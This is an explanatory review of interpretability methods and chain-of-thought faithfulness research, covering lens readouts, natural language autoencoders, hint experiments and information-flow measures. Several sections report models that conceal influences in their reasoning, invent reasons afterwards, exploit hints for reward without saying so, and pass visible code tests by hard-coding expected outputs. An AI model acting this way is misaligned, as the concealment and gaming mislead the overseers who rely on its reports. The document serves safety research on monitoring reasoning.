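Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, warns that a readout alone is only a correlation. A concept might appear in it without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues found an example when they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language with several different tasks. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout in every task. When they replaced that concept with "French", the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence in the middle of the text.

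A model can also use information that never appears in the readout, so a step's absence from the readout is poor evidence that the model skipped it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places although the readout contained no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered 46. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties moved that answer to 65 but did not affect the line breaks.

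To find out what depends on the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation and summarisation fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Removing so much at once could put the model in an unfamiliar state, but general disruption would probably have damaged the easier tasks too. On school maths problems, the removal reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

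### Limits of the lens

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words, and other concepts may not appear clearly at all. In the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the averaged matrix can't decode it. Even a clear readout has no structure, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

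In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, Nanda distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and says the lens mainly finds variables. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but considers the J-space only an approximation of it. He expects errors in this approximation to matter more when researchers change a concept than when they only read it.

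Nanda considers another explanation of the two-step results. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might add a general direction for French things to a direction for capitals. The sum could be close to "Paris" without the model computing France as a separate step. The same could be true of California and Sacramento. Nanda thinks this unlikely in Claude, because swapping the middle fact worked better than swapping the answer in the layers where it should if the model reasons in two steps.

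The evidence from another model is weaker. Nanda and two collaborators repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that is less capable than Claude. The multilingual and typing-error experiments worked. But on two-step facts, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the middle fact, perhaps because the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes by his team or to the weaker model, so the failures don't refute the results on Claude, though they leave open how widely those results apply.

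The replication also unexpectedly found that when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the readout often contained Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". The model normally recognised the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a joke, but when the researchers pushed its internal vectors away from these tokens, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Nanda suggests that the tokens may represent a procedure for resolving the ambiguity, which would go beyond representing variables. The evidence is preliminary, since simply removing the tokens had little effect and pushing a vector hard can disrupt a model in other ways.

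### Describing a state in sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore trained models to describe internal vectors in ordinary English. The method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, works as follows:

1. Record the residual-stream vector at one token position, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
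2. Give the vector to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, in place of a token. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Give only this text to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original vector.
4. Adjust both copies so that the reconstruction gets closer to the original.

The reconstructor never sees the original vector, so the text has to carry the information it needs. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance that the reconstruction recovers:

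score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average vector)

Both errors are mean squared distances. If always guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each vector. They then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

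To test whether a description was related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's original second line ended in "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's state at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

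This worked about half the time. Other attempts gave odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the vector outright, instead of adding the difference, didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most in a different layer. Outright replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used the layer in which earlier research had located the plan.

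Adding a vector that came from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse". A test with numbers avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's state. Odd numbers became much more common, although the edit added no word for them. But the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur with the public version of the model.

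### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld illustrate why a good reconstruction doesn't make a description right. Their example is the description that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The claim about softening bad news could then be missing or false without lowering the score. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

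They make the same point with the Dallas question. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas from either phrase would give them the same score. But only the first phrase contains any information about how Texas came into the answer.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives the objection some support. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which might suggest that the score rewards truth. But deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, and Šekrst and Geld argue that a reward for closeness would produce this result. The claims were also all about the text the model had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score can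 detect errors about what the model was doing. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, though the reconstructions improved.

The objection holds for the reconstruction score, but as Šekrst and Geld accept, it doesn't apply to a description whose predictions have passed a separate test. Even a successful intervention may not show which description of a state is correct. In the experiment with numbers, the altered state clearly influenced the choice, but it could have been a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a disposition to give even numbers.

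The developers similarly warn in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that descriptions can be wrong. One description from the carrot couplet, for example, quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Readers can check such details against the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer things that the vector doesn't contain.

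Other methods can sometimes confirm these descriptions. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and was relying on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

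Šekrst and Geld worry more about cases where nobody knows the truth, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tended to mention a test less often after they made the prompts more realistic. This suggests that some internal state tracks the difference, but the state might represent artificial wording instead of a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld propose that, within a description, developers separate the identification of a state from claims about what the state does, and mark any untested claims about its role as hypotheses.

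### How the steps connect

All three methods can suggest an intermediate step. To show that the model used it, researchers have to change it, and the methods differ most in what they reveal about the connection between steps:

| Method | Shows a step? | Shows that the model used it? | Shows how one step led to the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Yes, as a feature of the replacement model | Only with an intervention on the original model | Partly, through edges between features, with attention held fixed |
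| Jacobian lens | Yes, if a single token names the concept | Only with a swap or removal | Only indirectly, through the order of the steps and the effects of swaps |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes, but the description may be wrong | Only if an edited description changes the model's behaviour | No, since it describes one vector at a time |

Attribution graphs come closest to showing the connection, because their edges mark which features contributed to which. But in the Dallas example, the swap tested the Texas step and its effect on the answer, not every edge in between, so the original model might compute the capital of Texas differently from the transcoder.

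Swaps can still show what a step does without showing how it works. If replacing Texas with California inside the model changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the later part of the model seems to take a state and return its capital. That description is more useful than a route from "Dallas" to the output because it predicts what will happen with other states. But the Jacobian-lens swaps failed on 30% of the two-step questions even in the models where they worked best. In those cases, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have missed the direction in which the model stored the middle fact.

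## Does written reasoning explain the answer?

A chain of thought seems to offer what tools for exposing internal reasoning lack. Anyone can read it, and it lists the steps in order, with an explanation of how each led to the next. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, and then 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

The text is also part of the computation, because each written token goes back into the network at the first layer. This can avoid a problem that Yu and colleagues found in Llama 2, where the name of Mozart's mother reached the final position too late for the remaining layers to look up her husband. If the model writes the name down, it can start the second lookup at the first layer. When a problem has too many steps for one pass through the layers, a model may have to write some of them out.

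### When the model works out the answer

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before they start writing. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to set out its steps, so it would copy the equations, work out "B = 5", substitute that to get "A = 1 + 5" and finish with "A = 6".

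If the model had already reached 6 before writing its first step, its internal vectors should have contained 6 by then. The researchers looked for it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from the vector at one layer and position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the problem text got A right only 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time. Once the model was writing, the best probes were right almost every time. Results were similar in eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, though in one of them a probe got B right from the problem text 67.4% of the time.

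A failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks a piece of information, because the model might store it in a form the probe can't read. Kudo and colleagues therefore also patched in vectors from a different problem and checked whether the model gave that problem's answer. Patching the written steps could change the final answer to the other problem's, but patching the problem statement had little effect. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it relied on the "B = 5" just before and hardly at all on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". It seems to have copied the written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

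The researchers kept the written text fixed while changing the vectors, so the experiment shows that the answer depends on the steps once they are written. It doesn't show what determined the steps, a question Kudo and colleagues deliberately leave out.

Qwen2.5-7B was right 77.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 99.5% of the time when it first wrote just the value of B. A model can therefore rely on written steps even for problems it could often solve without them.

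### Influences that the text leaves out

The main evidence against treating written reasoning as an explanation comes from experiments that plant a cue in the prompt to change the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

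Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the first approach to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

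Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each kind of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer after a hint in the text, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. (A sixth kind of hint only moved the answer to the top of the list, so there was no text to acknowledge.) The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied widely between hints:

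| What the hint told the model | Changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

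Such rates are hard to compare between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, nearly twice as often as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the judge's criteria were broader, and that the model may have changed between the two experiments. The choice of judge matters even within Young's study, where Qwen3.5-27B's acknowledgment rate was 68.3% by one method and 98.9% by another.

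In a rougher count of keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have noticed. But the models were prompted to select one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to mention the hint.

### Parallel computation and sequential text

Barez and colleagues first argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer, and their 2026 version sets out four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful. Changing a step should affect what follows. The answer should depend on the stated steps, not on some other cause. The text should include every critical cause. The steps should also be sound by the relevant standard, such as logic or law. This last condition isn't strict, because a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately.

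A written chain of reasoning can fail to explain the answer in several ways. In one case, a prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. In another case, a model wrote that the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 was 16, then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The written value would give a perimeter of 33, but the value the model used would give 30.

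Barez and colleagues suggest that the architecture is partly responsible for the mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation. A Transformer computes many things at once, across many heads and MLPs, but text can only present them in sequence. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer, recognise 24 from the 8 times table and compute the division, all in parallel. Its written reasoning might describe long division. Parallel routes can also make a written step redundant. In one of their examples, a model explains that √144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12, but still answers 12 after researchers delete that step.

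This argument works best within the production of a single token. From one token to the next, a Transformer works in sequence, because it can't read "13" as an input until it has written it. In Kudo and colleagues' experiment, the order of the text matched the order in which the results became readable inside the model. Parallel computation is therefore a good reason to expect written reasoning to leave out steps, but a weaker reason to expect the steps it includes to be false. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call a chain that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false". They also acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel routes comes from smaller models.

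In practice, they say, researchers often don't check whether written reasoning is faithful. They estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it was. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. They still recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test it first.

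### Text that influences and text that discloses

A chain of thought can cause an answer without mentioning everything that shaped the chain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments test only whether the text mentions a particular influence. To find out whether text that never mentions a hint still passes on its effect, they divide that effect in two:

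direct effect = p(question with hint, original text) − p(question alone, original text)

indirect effect = p(question alone, text written with hint) − p(question alone, original text)

Suppose p, the probability of the hinted answer, is 0.10 when the model sees no hint and its reasoning text was written without one. Adding the hint but keeping that text raises p to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Removing the hint but inserting the text the model wrote under its influence gives a p of 0.40, which is 0.30 above the original 0.10. This indirect effect must come through the text, since the hint is gone.

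Zaman and Srivastava found that the hint about a professor's opinion had an indirect effect in all three of their main models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave away the answer, and generally smaller when black squares marked it.

So the text influenced the answer, but whether that makes it faithful depends on the definition. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for option C, and these arguments lead it to choose C. A reader learns how the answer followed from the arguments, but not that the professor's opinion prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava would call this text incomplete, but it is unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires all the causally important factors.

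Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument, that single chains are merely incomplete, is less convincing. Their evidence is that when Gemma 3 4B wrote 16 chains for the same question, at least one mentioned the professor nearly 90% of the time. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its chains would reach about the same rate (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and users normally see only one chain. For the other two hints, extra chains made little difference in the smaller models.

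Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed the reasoning itself. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that models almost always include (here, Einstein). They then inserted into the model's reasoning a first-person instruction to leave that item out. The instruction came with either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a more plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The experiment covered 15,000 ordinary responses and 30,000 with altered reasoning.

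Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item included, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
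| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

On average across the three models, 92% of the replies did not disclose the extreme reason. Many gave an invented one, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues used a strict criterion and, by their description, asked the question after all 30,000 altered responses, including those that still contained the item. Including those responses would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most, since it most often kept the item despite the insertion.

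In this experiment, the later reply was unfaithful, but the chain of thought contained the real reason for leaving out Einstein. The result is therefore evidence for reading a model's reasoning rather than asking about it afterwards, as was Claude's account of carrying the 1. It also shows that text in the reasoning can greatly change an answer. But the researchers wrote that text as an explicit instruction, so the reasoning that models write for themselves may have less influence.

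### When models skip their own steps

Training affects whether a model uses its written steps at all. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny Transformers on chains such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. A model can get the last number from the middle expression with one operation, or from the first expression with two. To see which expression it used, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

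Both methods fit error-free training data perfectly, but models trained on such data learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the simpler rule. To test this, they made the first expression harder, which made the written step more useful. The models then kept using the step at higher levels of error in the training data.

Errors in the middle step had the opposite effect. When the researchers replaced more of the middle numbers in the training data with random ones, the written step became less reliable for working out the answer. Past a threshold, the models stopped using it and calculated the answer from the original expression. Such a model can write a wrong step and still give the right answer, like the model that wrote 16 and used 13.

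Longer training could also make a model stop using the step. When 10% of the middle steps and 1% of the first expressions had errors, a model first followed the written step, then became uncertain whenever the two expressions disagreed, and eventually ignored the step. When the first expression had more errors than the middle step, the model kept using the step. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on written reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less faithful. Their models had only three layers and learned only by predicting the next token, whereas developers also train current reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

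*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied a full-sized model, GPT-OSS-20B, on three-digit addition, chosen because the model might manage it without writing anything. For 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. When the researchers changed a number in one step, such as 511 to 611, the next result followed the change only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it ignored an altered sum about half the time.

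The edits themselves may be partly responsible. For the second addition, changing the model's internal vectors in the middle layers usually changed the result, while changing them in the earliest layers usually didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect numbers that don't fit, and that the model then relies on something else. When they let the model continue writing after an edit, it corrected the error in writing in 73% of the 60 cases they checked by hand. A model may therefore use its text normally but stop using it when someone edits it. If so, editing experiments understate how much the text matters. Measuring the flow of information from unaltered text to the answer would avoid this problem.

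### What difficulty explains

Many of these results fit together once we consider whether the model could have reached the answer without the text. On a hinted multiple-choice question it easily could, because the prompt contains the suggested answer. Three-digit addition is an intermediate case, where the text sometimes matters. Kudo and colleagues' equations are harder to solve without writing out the steps, and the answer depended heavily on those steps. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be necessary computation on hard problems, and discuss judging its faithfulness task by task.

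But a model may need the text without needing its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. The extra tokens apparently allowed the models to do more internal computation. For the equations, patching in vectors from another problem's steps led the model to that problem's answer, which is evidence that the content mattered.

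A question's difficulty is a much poorer guide to what the written reasoning leaves out. Young used the same set of questions for every hint, and models acknowledged hints that presented the answer as illicitly obtained more than twice as often as hints that presented it as the model's own earlier answer. A model can also need its written steps and still leave out an influence on its answer. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem. A model might have to write out the calculation of the hypotenuse to get 13, and then copy 32 from the hint in the last line without mentioning the hint.

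## Can information flow show whether written reasoning was used?

A model that copies 32 from the hint in the triangle problem bypasses its written calculation. In principle, researchers could detect this by tracing information flow, without knowing what the hint was. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer, without going directly from the prompt to the answer. Because this definition doesn't refer to hints, the same measures could work on any task.

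### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Jia and colleagues require three properties:

Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Necessity: A depends causally on C

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Reasoning is therefore sufficient if someone who reads it can tell what the answer will be. I is conditional mutual information, which here means how much the prompt would still reduce that reader's uncertainty. If the reasoning is complete, the prompt adds nothing. Reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer. (Circuit researchers use two of the same words for tests of network components, but here all three properties belong to the text.)

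Each property can hold without the other two:

| What the model does | Sufficient? | Complete? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" but always answers 32 because of a hint | Yes | No | No |
| Writes "Let me think", then guesses a coin toss at random | No | Yes | No |
| Writes only "The hypotenuse is 13" and takes the other two sides from the prompt | No | No | Yes |

The first case depends on Jia and colleagues' use of a separate model to measure sufficiency. That model would assign a high probability to 30 without being given the actual answer, 32. If we calculated both quantities from the same probabilities, I(P; A | C) could never exceed H(A | C), so reasoning that fully determined the answer would also be complete.

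The coin toss passes the completeness test only because nothing predicts the answer. In the last case, a direct path from prompt to answer is harmless, because the model needs the 5 and the 12 and any reader can see where they came from. Failing the test is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that there is a hidden one.

Researchers can edit the written reasoning to test whether it was necessary, as Lanham and colleagues did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, inserts an error to see whether the model follows it.

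### Entropy, masks and gradients

For completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues use a form of attention knockout. They stop the answer's tokens from reading either the prompt or the reasoning, and measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

direct effect = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A large direct effect suggests that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to its answer, while a large necessity score suggests that it used its reasoning.

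This mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt directly, but the reasoning tokens can still attend to it, and their internal vectors may carry information that the words don't express. A hint could therefore reach the answer through those vectors without appearing in the written reasoning. Giving a separate model only the written reasoning would prevent this.

The third kind of measure uses gradients. For each token t, g(t) is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding, or roughly how much a tiny change to the token would affect the answer. The researchers sum g(t) over the prompt and over the reasoning, then divide each sum by the total for all tokens. If the sums are 3 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer itself, the prompt's share is 30% and the reasoning's is 60%. They count the reasoning as more faithful when the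 prompt's share is lower and the reasoning's is higher.

Gradients describe only the effects of small changes. Also, the shares are sums over tokens, so long reasoning may score well partly because of its length.

### Do the measures pick the more faithful model?

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases where a hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful.

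The entropy and gradient measures clearly separated the two models and ranked them correctly. The masking measure of necessity also separated them clearly, but in the wrong order. The hint may partly explain this. Masking blocks the answer's access to the reasoning but leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that had openly reasoned from the hint could still give the same answer.

The masking measure of the direct effect becomes unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues found that the score rose and fell with the model's certainty in a model trained to repair code. In a hypothetical case with two possible answers, a mask that lowers the probability of one answer from 60% to 50% gives a divergence of about 0.02, while a mask that lowers it from 100% to 90% gives about 0.11, five times as much for the same ten-point change. Trained models are often nearly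 certain, so the researchers rely mainly on gradients.

This is a modest test because, with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The standard of comparison was also whether the text mentions the hint, not whether the model used the text.

### Training models to use their reasoning

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models route more information through their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives rewards for good ones, and has its weights updated accordingly. The researchers left the answers and rewards alone and changed only the update, in four ways:

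- The update mask stops the answer from reading the prompt while the update is calculated.
- The gradient mask lets the answer read the prompt but keeps the update from directly reinforcing that connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning's positions contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the prompt's internal vectors, so that the model learns to depend on them less.

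In one task, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt, and the guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. Each of the four changes made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

A model could learn to mention the guess in its reasoning without using that reasoning to answer. To test this, the researchers changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient or either mask, changing it in the reasoning had an effect that was about as large or larger. The results for FACT were less consistent.

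On the second task, two larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing visible tests. With every training method, they learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning, and the gradient mask didn't help. The other three changes made it appear much more often.

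The third test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained on mathematics without hints and then received wrong hints. The masks required too much computation at this size, so the researchers compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training. The two versions solved about the same number of problems without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. When the model followed a hint, its reasoning became less likely to reflect that hint as ordinary training continued. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly.

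The changes therefore mostly made shortcuts visible instead of removing them, which is still useful to someone monitoring the model. *CASE* (2026) has similar aims but combines training with a constraint applied when the model answers.

### Passing influence along the text

So far, the reasoning has counted as a single block. To find out which written step mattered, and which part of the prompt that step came from, researchers need to trace influence within the text. Many methods score how strongly each part of the prompt affected each generated token, then add up the scores. This leaves out the influence of one generated token on another. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include it in a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations):

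1. For each generated sentence, score the influence of everything before it, using any existing attribution method.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Trace each earlier generated sentence's share back to whatever influenced that sentence, until all the influence reaches the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens. He gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Leave the question itself aside, and say that the written 12 owes 0.9 to the first sentence and 0.1 to the second. The final line owes 0.1 directly to the first sentence, 0.3 directly to the second and 0.6 to the written 12. The totals are then:

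first sentence: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

second sentence: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

Direct influence alone would rank the second sentence higher, although the first supplied most of what the model needed. If B is the matrix of direct shares, the general formula adds up paths of every length:

total influence = B + B² + B³ + … = B(I − B)⁻¹

This resembles attention rollout, except that influence passes from sentence to sentence instead of from layer to layer.

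Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. On school maths problems, CAGE beat the direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. On two other datasets, it beat them in all 40 comparisons that used the larger models, by 11% on average.

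Their larger headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different test. It measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed to solve a maths problem, rather than irrelevant sentences the researchers had added. CAGE scored higher in 17 of those 20 comparisons. But this test is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it depends on the assumption that the model used the sentences a person would use.

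Other studies find that indirect influence matters. In conversations where one turn depends on another through a turn in between, *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that direct scores recovered the correct links with an F1 score below 35%, compared with 70% for recursive tracing. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about images. An officer's cap, an important part of the picture, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all its paths.

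Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction "rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation". CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which discards evidence against an answer. It also makes the shares add up to 1, so a sentence that the model recalled from its weights is still attributed entirely to the earlier text. The removal test checks only the scores for the prompt, so passing it doesn't confirm every link between the written steps.

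### When the flow between steps breaks

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares information flow in correct and incorrect reasoning. It scores connections much as the study of label words did, by multiplying attention weight by sensitivity, but averages the scores over whole steps. The resulting map shows how strongly each step, and the final summary, depends on the question and on earlier steps.

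Incorrect answers had two typical patterns. In the early layers, the model relied mostly on the step it was writing and too little on the question, which Xu and colleagues call shallow lock-in. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster than it did for correct answers, which they call deep decay, so the summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps.

A wrong answer might cause these patterns rather than result from them. Xu and colleagues therefore built StepFlow, a repair that needs no retraining. In the lowest quarter of the layers, it guarantees a minimum share of attention to the question while the model reasons, and to the reasoning while the model writes its summary. In the highest quarter, it adds a small amount of the previous step's average content to the start of the next step.

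StepFlow raised accuracy for all six model configurations on all six benchmarks. R1-Distill-32B improved most on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where its accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7%. Its average across the 2024 and 2025 competitions rose from 63.8% to 70.6%, with about a third more computation. Using the same extra computation for longer reasoning raised the average to only 65.0%.

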